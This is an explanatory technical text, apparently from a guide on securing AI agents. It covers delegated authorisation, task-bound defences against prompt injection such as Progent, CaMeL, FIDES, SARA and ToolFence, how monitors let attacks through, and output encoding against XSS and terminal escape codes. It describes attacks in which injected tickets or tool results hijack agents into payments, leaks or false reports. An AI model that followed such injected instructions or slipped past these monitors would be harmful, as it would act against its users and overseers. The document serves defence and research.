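To issue a refund, the order server has to call the payment service with a separate token from that service's own authorisation server. Forwarding the token it received from the agent would be easiest, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. The order server may accept only tokens meant for itself.

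The ban protects the refund cap, because if the payment service accepted tokens meant for the order server, a client could send its token straight to the payment service and bypass the order server's checks. Model Context Protocol also warns that forwarded tokens make logs misleading, since requests may appear to come from someone other than the server that sent them. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

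The specification does not define how the order server gets a token for the payment service that still identifies the staff member. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), written in May before the latest revision, reports that every enterprise integration is improvising this step. OAuth has a standard for it, Token Exchange (RFC 8693), in which a service trades a token it has received for a new one with the same user and a different audience, but the July revision doesn't include it in its list of standards.

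A developer who can't forward the token or exchange it for another may well give the order server a service account at the payment service. The order server then receives the agent's call under the staff member's identity but calls the payment service under the account's, so the service-account design returns between those two servers. The shop can accept this if the order server is the only program that can use the account and checks the staff member's rights before every payment. The payment service can't make that check because it never receives the staff member's identity.

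Some MCP servers act as proxies, connecting many clients to an outside service under a single client identity. Once a user has approved the proxy, the service may skip the consent screen even when a different client requests access. Model Context Protocol treats this as a confused deputy problem and requires the proxy to get the user's consent separately for each client.

### When one agent asks another

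Users can gain access in the same way when one agent delegates work to another. Suppose the northern staff member asks why so many parcels are late this month. The support agent passes the question to a reporting agent run by the logistics team, which has its own account with access to every region. The reporting agent queries the database and returns a list of late parcels, including the names and addresses of southern customers. The support agent shows the list to the staff member, who has no right to see those customers' details.

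Every check applied its policy correctly. The staff member may use the support agent, the support agent may contact the reporting agent, and the reporting agent may read all the orders. But no software compared the staff member's rights with the data returned. This happened without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it by submitting a ticket that gets the support agent to make the same request.

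If each agent passes along the user's identity, the rights can only shrink. When the user has rights U, the support agent has grant G₁ and the reporting agent has grant G₂, the database permits U ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂, and each further agent adds another term to the intersection. If the reporting agent instead acts under its own account, the database permits everything in G₂, regardless of U and G₁.

Token Exchange covers part of this. The new token can record the user, the current agent and the agents before it. But the standard requires services to base access decisions on the user and the current agent, and the record of earlier agents is for information only. The support agent's limits therefore carry over only if the authorisation server narrows the token's scope at each exchange.

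Sometimes an agent needs rights that its user lacks. The shop might have a fraud agent that reads a customer's full payment history and tells staff whether a refund looks suspicious. Under a strict intersection, the agent couldn't read the history because the staff member can't. The shop can give the agent the extra rights and restrict its output, for example to "yes" or "no" about one order. This still widens access, but deliberately and in a way the shop can inspect. Letting the agent answer in free text gives much less assurance, since an attacker could inject an instruction to quote the history.

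### Authorisation propagation

Tallam (2026), of the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza AI, argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that these failures would remain even if nobody could inject instructions into a model. He divides the problem into three questions: what authority an agent inherits from whoever delegates to it, whether combined results reveal more than their sources, and whether authority is still valid at the end of a long job.

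Tallam's survey of recent proposals includes a token design by Prakash for inherited authority, in which each agent in a chain adds to the token it received and can't remove anything. The token resembles the capabilities that Hardy favoured because it carries both the authority and its limits. Prakash's implementation verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check at every step, and rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. The tests are weaker evidence about deployed systems, where somebody also has to choose the right limits to put in the token.

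Intersecting rights doesn't control what an agent can learn by combining results. Suppose a staff member may read anonymous complaints, which include a date and a postcode, and delivery records, which include the same details and a name. An agent can match the two and identify the people who complained, even though each lookup was within the staff member's rights. Tallam cites an attack that split a legitimate request into subtasks that were harmless individually but together broke security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. A server could refuse to let one job read both sources, but somebody must first recognise that combining them is dangerous.

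Stale authority becomes a bigger problem as agents make calls faster. If a token remains valid for a time T after the shop withdraws the user's rights, and the agent makes v calls per second, up to v × T calls can go through without authority. At ten calls a second, a five-minute token allows 3,000 calls, while a human clicking once every ten seconds could make only 30. Parakhin, whose work Tallam also surveys, limits tokens by the number of calls instead. If the agent has to renew its token after every n calls, no more than n can go through after the withdrawal, however fast the agent works. These renewals add traffic to the authorisation server.

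Tallam concludes that researchers are converging on the problem but don't yet have a complete architecture. He proposes checking authority at every retrieval, every delegation and every combination of results. Checking retrievals is ordinary complete mediation, but checking combined results is still more of a goal than a worked-out method.

### Official work on agent identity

Governments and standards bodies are at an earlier stage than the products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents inside companies. The project was meant to link agents to specific users, log agents' actions under their own identities, and track the source of the data that influenced each action. The initial scope excluded agents from untrusted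 outside sources. The paper also asked the public how to handle "on behalf of" delegation and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's August post drew on them and recommended building on OAuth and other existing standards. It also pointed to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry authorisation details through a chain of services and narrow them as each service delegates to the next. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments, but the draft project description has not been published yet. The page now calls AI "SI", short for "Super Intelligence".

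Standards writers have produced more proposals than most developers could follow. Flanagan (2026) compiled a guide to them in December and found two independent proposals for agent authorisation that were both named AAuth (*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). One would extend OAuth. Developers building an agent now would do better to use the published OAuth standards than to wait for one of the proposals to be adopted, since the user, client, audience and scope will probably matter whichever succeeds.

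### Using the rights the user has

Identity-bound authorisation limits the agent to what its user may do, provided that every service checks the user's rights. But an attacker who controls the agent can still use those rights.

The harm therefore depends on who opens the ticket. With delegated rights alone, a hostile ticket can get a £50 refund if the northern desk opens it, or up to £500 and the orders of all three regions if a supervisor does. An attacker can try to reach a supervisor by writing the sort of complaint that staff escalate. The agent's own grant can limit the harm because it stays the same whoever uses the agent. The shop can restrict a supervisor's agent to £20 refunds and leave larger ones to be done by hand.

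If the agent chats with customers directly, it should run with the customer's rights, so that the customer's instructions can't reach any data the customer couldn't already see. When a staff member uses the agent to answer a ticket, the server could also limit order lookups to the ticket author's own orders. This would prevent the theft of other customers' data even if a supervisor opened the ticket. But the agent then couldn't answer questions that cover many customers, such as which parcels are late this week.

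Even this limit would allow an £18 refund on the attacker's own order. To refuse that call, the server would need to check whether the staff member had asked for a refund.

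## Checking a call against the user's request

If the staff member asked the agent only to summarise the morning's tickets, the £18 refund to a hostile ticket's author is wrong because nobody requested it. To refuse the refund, the server needs a task-bound policy, which permits only the calls that this request requires.

Such a policy is harder to write than a refund limit because people make requests in ordinary language and often can't supply every detail at the start. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several designs, which differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to a language model.

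### Filling in an action or adding one

A policy that stopped anything the agent reads from affecting its calls would be safe but nearly useless. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search for the file to get its identifier, then use that identifier in a later call. But the search result may also contain a request to send a copy to an outside address. The paper calls the use of the identifier "runtime instantiation", because it fills in an action the user authorised. It calls sending the extra copy "authority expansion", because that adds an action the user didn't authorise.

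The data's origin doesn't show which of these is happening, because the identifier and the outside address arrive in the same untrusted search result. The presence of an instruction doesn't show it either. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a website that emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. A stranger wrote that instruction, but a user who asked the agent to log in wants the agent to follow it.

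The distinction is harder to draw when the request is vague. "Summarise the tickets" clearly excludes refunds, but "Deal with the tickets" may include them, and the model then decides who gets one by reading what the customers wrote. SARA, the system proposed in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, does not cover the extreme case in which a user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. No policy derived from that request could block the document's instructions, so the shop would have to rely on its refund cap.

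### Rules written for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses a task's policy as rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow a message to one named recipient, or a search for one subject line. Ordinary code compares each call with the rules, applies any prohibition first, and blocks a call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules. It bases the first version on only the user's request and the list of tools, so an attacker cannot influence that version.

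The rules may have to change as the agent learns more. In the running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
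3. The agent looks up the Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If it fools the model, the model proposes a rule that allows the agent to send email.

An SMT solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. The new policy takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A is the set of calls a policy allows. The narrowing at step 3 passes this check. The changes at steps 2 and 4 add permissions, so they need approval from a person or a predefined rule. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An attacker who manipulates a narrowing gains no new permissions but might remove one that the task needs.

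Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel and Slack tasks and plants injections in the data. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in these runs the approver accepted every policy expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the figures mainly measure how well a model writes policies. The initial policy alone, which the model wrote before anyone could inject anything, cut AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer brought it to zero.

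*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that a hostile tool result may cause an update to loosen them. The approval step answers the second objection only if the approver pays attention, which is at least plausible because only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions. The first objection remains, because the solver can prove that one policy is narrower than another but can't check whether either matches what the user meant.

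### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A "privileged" model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and applies the policy before every tool call.

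For the quarterly report, the plan might be to search for the file and send the result to Alice. The hostile search result arrives after the plan is fixed, so it can't add a step, but hostile data can still corrupt a value. If the plan has the quarantined model look up Alice's address in an old email, the email's author may have supplied a false one. The interpreter records that the address came from that email, and the policy can forbid the agent to send anything to an address from such a source.

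A fixed plan works poorly for tasks that can't be planned in advance. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports larger losses. Task completion without attacks fell from 87.7% to 71.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 72.5% to 40.9% with GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers along the way, GPT-4o-mini's completion fell from 65.0% to 25.3%. These figures come from a paper proposing a rival design, and both models are small. The gap between the two models suggests that much of the loss depends on how well the model writes plans.

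CaMeL's plans are programs in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. The approach comes from information-flow control, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1976.

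Labels combine in a fixed way. Text that draws on any untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cal may read one document, and Bob, Cal and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cal may read a summary of both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, build two basic policies on these labels:

- A call with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
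- A call may send data to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read the data.

The recipient rule limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent one. A hijacked agent could still send data to the wrong person, as long as that person is entitled to read it.

Applying the labels directly would stop most agents from working, because once an untrusted email enters the model's input, everything the model then produces is labeled untrusted, including its next tool call. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then write "send variable 1 to Alice" without reading the email. The tool and recipient remain trusted, and a policy for that tool can accept an untrusted message body.

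When the next step depends on the content of a variable, FIDES can pass the variable to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker may control the answer, but a yes or no carries only one bit and can't contain an instruction. This is a strong limit when the harm requires a new recipient or a new command. It helps less when the question is whether a customer deserves a refund, because the attacker only has to change the answer to yes.

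With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent and none against FIDES. They left out attacks that the policies allow, such as certain Slack messages, and attacks that only change the wording of a text. They also labelled a field untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. The result therefore shows that FIDES enforces its policies when the labels are right.

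Across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, the undefended agent completed between 70% and 99%, while the agent with FIDES completed between 41% and 59%. A stronger model recovered some of the loss, with OpenAI's o1 raising completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The policy itself caused many of the remaining failures. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted, even though the user wanted the payment made.

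### Letting a model judge part of the question

ToolFence and SARA try to recover such tasks by letting a model decide some cases that fixed rules would refuse.

In ToolFence, a model translates the request into capabilities before the agent reads anything. Each capability names a tool, a number of uses, and a permitted source for every sensitive argument. The source may be the request or a specific field in a specific tool's output. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker plants text elsewhere telling the agent to send the $100 to a different account. Both payments use the same tool and amount, so a list of permitted tools can't distinguish them. ToolFence's monitor, which is ordinary code, blocks the second because the account number didn't come from the bill. Li and colleagues call this attack within-tool hijacking and count 85 examples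 among AgentDojo's 629 pairings of a user's task with an attack. In another 524, the attack needs a tool that the user's task doesn't.

If no capability covers a call, a separate model reviews the user's request and the proposed action, and may grant a new capability. The monitor then checks the call again. In an experiment on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the checks on argument sources raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model barely changed attack success, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

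On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to zero, while task completion fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. It did much worse on AgentLAB, where attackers spread an injection over several records that the agent finds one after another, and attack success fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues found that such records can make a malicious step look necessary to the task, so the reviewing model may grant too broad a permission. In a separate test of the monitor, all five wrongly accepted calls came from one task. The user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so the monitor accepted the number after correctly tracing it to the request.

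SARA relies more on models. One model lists the effects that the request allows. Another examines each tool result separately and records any action that the result instructs the agent to take, along with its arguments. SARA keeps this record for the rest of the task. Before a later call with side effects, a review checks whether the call serves the user's goal, whether the objects it uses came from earlier authorised steps, and whether each argument has independent support. An address that first appeared in one of the recorded actions can't gain support just because it appears again in a later search. Without this rule, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%.

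*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* acknowledges that SARA gives no formal guarantee, since its models can misjudge. SARA's design also has a weakness, because it allows calls by default, instead of denying them, until the examining model notices an urged action and the full review begins. An injection that this model overlooks therefore escapes the review as well. The tests used four fixed styles of attack, so they show little about how well SARA resists an attacker who studies the examining model.

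The table gives AgentDojo results for all five designs, with the undefended agent's figure before each arrow.

| Design | What ordinary code decides | What a model decides | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (GPT-4o) | Whether a call matches the rules; whether an update adds permissions | What the rules say | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| CaMeL (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | Whether the policy allows values from these sources in the call | The plan; values taken from untrusted text | 33.3% → 0.3% | 87.7% → 71.7% |
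| FIDES (GPT-4o) | Whether the labels allow the call | The plan; answers about hidden text | 152 → 0 attacks | 70–99% → 41–59% |
| SARA (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | Whether to start a review; whether all its conditions hold | What the request allows; which actions a text urges; much of the review | 33.3% → 0.6% | 87.7% → 81.2% |
| ToolFence (Qwen3-max) | Whether the tool, argument sources and number of uses match | The capabilities and any additions | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |

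Only the CaMeL and SARA rows are directly comparable, because they come from the same test. In that test, SARA completed more tasks than CaMeL but let through slightly more attacks. Li and colleagues also ran CaMeL with Qwen3-max. It stopped every attack but completed only 43.1% of tasks, and it took about 13 times as long as the undefended agent, compared with 1.6 times for ToolFence.

### Four monitors and the same attacks

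Each team chose its own models and attacks, so these results don't show how much the quality of a check matters. Aljumaily and colleagues addressed this in November 2026 with a single test environment of 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read emails, files, web pages and databases. The other seven have side effects, such as sending email, changing a configuration or adjusting industrial equipment. A separate program scored each attack by its effects, independently of the defence.

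They built four monitors of increasing strictness:

- an allow-list, which checks only the tool's name;
- a naive monitor, which also checks the arguments as plain text;
- a hardened monitor, which converts the arguments to a standard form before checking them;
- a task-bound monitor, which permits only what the user's request authorises and stops confidential data from leaving.

Of the 33 attack variants that worked, the allow-list would admit 27, the naive monitor 18, the hardened monitor 6 and the task-bound monitor 1.

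The drop from 18 to 6 comes from argument normalisation. A naive check can fail when a value can be written in more than one way, or when the tool parses it differently from the check. Suppose the shop's policy allows email only to its own domain, and the check compares only the last few letters of the recipient field. It will pass an outside domain that ends in the same letters, or a list of recipients in which only the last address is permitted. A hardened check splits the field into separate addresses, extracts each full domain and compares it with the permitted one.

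Those counts describe the monitors' code. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the environment with two real open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal. "Marked text" means labelling untrusted passages in the prompt, and the detector is the same model prompted to spot injections.

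| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning and marked text | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and detector | 10% | 0% |
| Allow-list | 42% | 67% |
| Naive monitor | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened monitor | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Task-bound monitor, marked text and detector | 0% | 0% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the larger model still proposed the attacker's call in 84% of episodes, but the monitor blocked most of these calls. The larger model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks with or without the monitor. The smaller model completed 71% of its tasks with the monitor and 50% without it, because the monitor also blocked unauthorised calls that the model made by mistake.

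With the 7B model, combining marked text with a detector stopped every attack, and the agent completed every ordinary task. The combination therefore beat the task-bound monitor on this test, which counts against favouring deterministic controls. However, the attacks came from fixed families and were not adapted to the detector, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to similar defences. With the smaller model, the same combination let through 10% of attacks and reduced completed tasks to 37%. A detector looks worth adding, but its success rate has to be measured again for each model and attacker.

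The hardened monitor did no better than the naive one here, although it did much better in the code test. The real models copied the attacker's arguments more or less as written and didn't search for spellings that would pass. Normalisation helps against an attacker who tries different spellings.

The task-bound monitor achieved its low rates with the right policy for every task, because its policy was the same list of authorised actions that the judging program used. A deployed system has to derive its policy from the user's request, a step that Progent and ToolFence give to a model. In the simulated part of the study, harm rose steadily as more rules were missing from the policy. The real-model results cover only two small models, so they are weak evidence of how often a leading model would propose such calls.

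### Permitted calls with harmful content

Every attack that passed the task-bound monitor in the real-model runs came from one task. The user had asked for a report on pressure readings, and the injected instruction was to write something false in it. The agent was supposed to write a report and wrote it to the right place, so no argument check could have caught the attack.

This also explains the 7.7% figure, which is one task in 13. If the 156 episodes were spread evenly, each task ran 12 times, and the 7B model wrote the false report every time. The smaller model did so twice. A test with more report-writing tasks would have produced a higher percentage with the same monitor. The true rate may also be higher, because the judging program counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

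Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model that tries every attack in every variant. With the task-bound monitor in place, the model still caused no severe action, but it achieved some attacker's goal in 23.1% of episodes, or three tasks in 13. They give a permitted email containing a phishing link as another example of this kind of harm. The average harm was only 0.69 on their scale of 0 to 10, but that low score depends on rating harm by the tool used, so writing any file counts as 3. A file with a false pressure reading could do far more harm if someone relies on it to run a plant.

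The shop faces the same problem whenever a staff member asks the agent to reply to a customer. The server can check that the message goes to the right customer, but it can't easily check whether a promise in the message is true. Where possible, it can replace free text with structured fields, for example by inserting the delivery date from the order record instead of letting the model write it. Somebody has to read whatever text the model still writes.

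### Asking a person

A human reviewer can judge content that a rule can't, but gets tired and may give in to repeated requests. If a reviewer independently catches each bad request with probability h, the chance that at least one of n bad requests gets through is 1 − hⁿ. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests has a 65% chance of missing at least one out of 10, and a 93% chance of missing at least one out of 25. Real reviewers may do worse. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which users accepted the vast majority of permission prompts.

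The simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues assumes this decline. Its reviewer starts by catching 90% of bad requests, does worse as the workload grows, and loses a further 7% of its remaining accuracy after each request. By the tenth request, it catches fewer than half. These numbers are assumptions, and the study did not test human approval with a real model or person, so the results are useful mainly for comparing designs.

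With a reviewer and no monitor, the compromised model always got a severe action approved eventually. Even when the reviewer never tired, it succeeded in 92.6% of episodes because it could keep asking. Behind the task-bound monitor, asking a person to approve calls to the most dangerous tools made no difference, since the monitor had already blocked every unauthorised use of them. Review helped when it covered low-risk calls made after the agent had read untrusted text, reducing the attacker's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%.

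That improvement required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task, in a simulation where 40% of ordinary sessions included untrusted text. A support agent reads customers' tickets in nearly every session, so its staff would see more requests and tire of reviewing them sooner. The shop could limit review to messages that contain a link or a promise of money.

If the server automatically refuses approval requests after a set number, an attacker can't keep asking until somebody approves. For the reviewer without a monitor, a cap of one request per episode cut severe actions from 100% to 17.3%, while a cap of four cut them only to 73.2%. With the task-bound monitor, a cap of one lowered average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and the task completion rate by about half a percentage point. An attacker could also use up the cap deliberately, so that the staff member's own request is refused and has to be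 done by hand.

This review does not cover the agent's ordinary replies unless the shop includes them. Shi and colleagues place attacks on text output outside Progent's scope, and FIDES by default treats a reply to the user as having no consequences. A hostile ticket can therefore still affect the summary in the staff member's browser, including any links and images.

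## Encoding model output for the program that reads it

Suppose the agent's summary of a ticket quotes the customer's order note, `Ann's "gift" <large>; blue`. If the shop's software puts the summary into a web page unchanged, the browser treats `<large>` as a tag, an instruction for how the page looks or behaves. It doesn't recognise the tag and displays nothing in its place, so the staff member can't see which size to pack. An attacker can put working code in the page the same way. This attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS), and the attacker's code runs in someone else's browser, where it can use that person's login session.

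MITRE's *CWE-116*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault. A program builds a structured message, such as a web page or a database query, for another program but doesn't properly encode the data in it, so the message loses its intended structure. Output encoding prevents this by rewriting the data for one rendering context, meaning the language and position in which the next program will interpret it. An encoder is correct for a context if, for every string s, the next program finds the same structure around the encoded s as around a plain word and reads the value there as exactly s.

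### Measures with similar names

MITRE lists "output encoding", "output validation" and "output sanitization" as alternative terms for the same weakness, although they do different things to a text.

Validation rejects text that doesn't fit a rule. It works well for an order number, which should contain only digits, and badly for free text. MITRE gives the example of the surname O'Reilly. Any sensible rule for names would accept it, but its apostrophe can break a database query. Removing the apostrophe would protect the query but record the wrong name.

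Sanitisation removes the dangerous parts of a text and keeps the rest. The shop needs it to show bold type and tables in the agent's replies, because encoding would display the formatting codes instead. Sanitisation is harder to get right than encoding because software has to decide which markup is safe. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* warns that changing the text afterwards can undo the protection, and that sanitising libraries need regular updates because people keep finding ways around them. Some sanitisers return a string that the browser has to parse again, and web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* says the second parsing can give a different result from the first. The browser's own Sanitizer API avoids this problem, and Chrome for Developers recommends it where browsers support it.

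Content moderation checks what a text means, for instance whether it is abusive. This doesn't establish whether the text is safe to display, since even a polite sentence can contain a working script.

### A trusted user and an untrusted reply

The shop trusts the staff member who asks for a summary, but whoever wrote the ticket can also influence it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user, validating what it sends to other software and encoding what it sends to people.

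Filtering the input does not replace encoding the output. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) notes that the attacker supplies the harmful text directly in older web attacks, whereas the model generates it in attacks on LLM applications. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an attack on DeepSeek's chat website in which the prompt contained a disguised script with no visible tags. The model decoded the script on request, and the page ran it because its developers had assumed that the model's replies were safe to display.

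The security firm Quarkslab took over a customer's live platform by exploiting the same assumption. Its testers got a chatbot to include a script in a reply. At first the script ran only in their own conversation, but the server let any logged-in user open any conversation by its address. When an administrator opened a link to the testers' conversation, the script could copy the administrator's session cookie, and the testers could log in with it. Quarkslab mainly recommended validating and encoding every response, which would have stopped the script from running. Preventing users from reading one another's conversations would also have required an authorisation check.

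### One note in six places

The table shows the correct form of the order note in six contexts. An HTML attribute is a setting inside a tag, such as the title that appears when the mouse rests on an item. A terminal is the text window in which developers type commands and often run coding agents.

| Context | Correct form | If software inserts the note unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| HTML text | `Ann&#x27;s &quot;gift&quot; &lt;large&gt;; blue` | The browser doesn't display `<large>` |
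| HTML attribute | `title="Ann&#x27;s &quot;gift&quot; &lt;large&gt;; blue"` | The title ends at `Ann's`, and the rest becomes other attributes and page text |
| URL parameter | `note=Ann%27s%20%22gift%22%20%3Clarge%3E%3B%20blue` | Many programs end the address at the first space |
| SQL value | `'Ann''s "gift" <large>; blue'` | The value ends at `Ann`, and the query fails |
| Shell argument | `'Ann'\''s "gift" <large>; blue'` | The apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes, and the command fails |
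| Terminal | `Ann's "gift" <large>; blue` | Nothing goes wrong, because the note contains no control characters |

The two HTML forms match only because this encoder also replaces quotation marks. An encoder that replaced only angle brackets and ampersands would be enough for text between tags, but in an attribute, the first double quote in the title would end the value. The attribute value also needs quotation marks around it, because an unquoted value ends at the first space.

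In a URL, the HTML form loses most of the note. An ampersand starts a new parameter, and the browser sends nothing after a `#`, so the server receives only `Ann`. In SQL, the HTML form doesn't break the query, but the database stores the wrong text, and a later search for `Ann's` finds nothing. The SQL form fails in a shell, which joins the two quoted pieces and drops the doubled apostrophe, so the label reads `Anns "gift" <large>; blue`.

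These mistakes are minor because the note is harmless. MITRE describes a worse one, in which a program encodes a username for HTML and then passes it to a shell. HTML codes end in a semicolon, and a shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command. An attacker can therefore add a second command without typing a semicolon, because the encoder supplies it.

Printable characters are safe to display in a terminal. The invisible escape character is dangerous because it starts sequences that change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen, and HTML encoding leaves it intact. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* explored how language models can output these sequences themselves. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that it didn't filter the sequences out of text from tool servers. An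 attacker could use them to hide an instruction from the developer but not from the model, or to cover it with a fake report of a clean security scan. A developer who approves actions by reading the screen would then approve something different from what the screen showed.

Trail of Bits recommends replacing each escape character with a placeholder. This is sanitisation by the definition above, because it discards the original text. Software should also replace backspaces and stray carriage returns, which can overwrite text without an escape character.

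A prompt is also an output context, but no encoder makes text safe for a language model. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested HTML encoding on injected text that imitated the markers separating parts of a prompt. With GPT-4o mini, encoding cut the attack success rate from 56% to 12% for one style of marker and from 94% to 75% for another. HTML encoding doesn't change colons, so for a style that relies on them the rate stayed at 100%.

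### Keeping data out of the language

Encoding fails if a developer forgets it in one place. OWASP's *5.3.5 Context-specific output encoding is used*, a requirement in its standard for checking applications, reserves encoding for places with no parameterised or safer mechanism.

For a database, the safer mechanism is a parameterised query:

1. The program sends a query with placeholders, such as `INSERT INTO notes (order_id, text) VALUES (?, ?)`.
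2. The database parses the query, which fixes its structure.
3. The program sends the order number and the note separately, and the database stores them without parsing them as SQL.

The note needs no encoding because it never becomes part of the query's text. However, a placeholder can only stand for a value, so if the model chooses the sort column, the program has to check that choice against a list of permitted columns.

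An argument array does the same for commands. The program gives the operating system a list such as `["print-label", "--", note]` instead of one line for a shell to parse. No shell is involved, so quotes and semicolons have no special meaning. The label program still interprets its arguments and may treat a note that starts with a hyphen as an option. In many programs, the `--` prevents this by marking the end of the options. An argument array gives no protection if the called program runs its argument as code.

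The browser equivalent is `textContent`, a property that displays a string without parsing it as HTML. OWASP's cheat sheet says to give it the unencoded string, because an encoded one would appear on screen with codes such as `&lt;` in place of the original characters.

Template engines, which fill in standard pages and letters, need the same separation. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed the model's reply to the engine as the template itself. The engine evaluates any expressions in a template, so an attacker could run commands on the server by getting an expression into the reply. Given a fixed template with a slot for the reply, the engine would have treated the reply as data.

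### Encoding last

OWASP's *Encode and Escape Data* advises developers to encode text just before it reaches the program that will interpret it, because the context may not be known earlier. The order note could end up on a web page, a printed label and a terminal, each of which needs different encoding. If the shop encodes the note for HTML before saving it, the web page encodes it again and the staff member sees `Ann&#x27;s`, a problem that OWASP's *C4* calls double escaping. A gateway in front of the agent's tools is therefore a poor place to encode text, though it is a good place to check calls.

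Some text passes through two contexts. To build a link that searches for the note, the software encodes the note for a URL, assembles the address, and then encodes the whole address for an HTML attribute. The browser decodes the attribute first and then reads the URL. Encoding a parameter doesn't check where the link leads, so the software has to check the destination separately.

A mistake in encoding can also defeat an authorisation check. In another of MITRE's examples, a chat program lets everyone send messages but lets only administrators ban users. The front end checks the command and passes it to a back end that accepts several commands on one line, separated by a vertical bar. If the encoder leaves that bar unchanged, an ordinary user can add a bar and a ban command to a message, and the back end will carry out the ban because the front end checked only the message command.

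If the software displays the agent's answer as the model writes it but checks it only once it is complete, the browser may run a script before the check. Checking each fragment separately doesn't work either, because dangerous code can be split across fragments, as Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) points out. It recommends sanitising all the text received so far each time a fragment arrives, and stopping the display if the sanitiser removes anything.

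Plain text is easier to stream. HTML encoding replaces one character at a time, so encoding two fragments separately gives the same result as encoding them together. Replacing the terminal's escape character also works fragment by fragment. Removing whole escape sequences doesn't, because a sequence may start in one fragment and end in the next.

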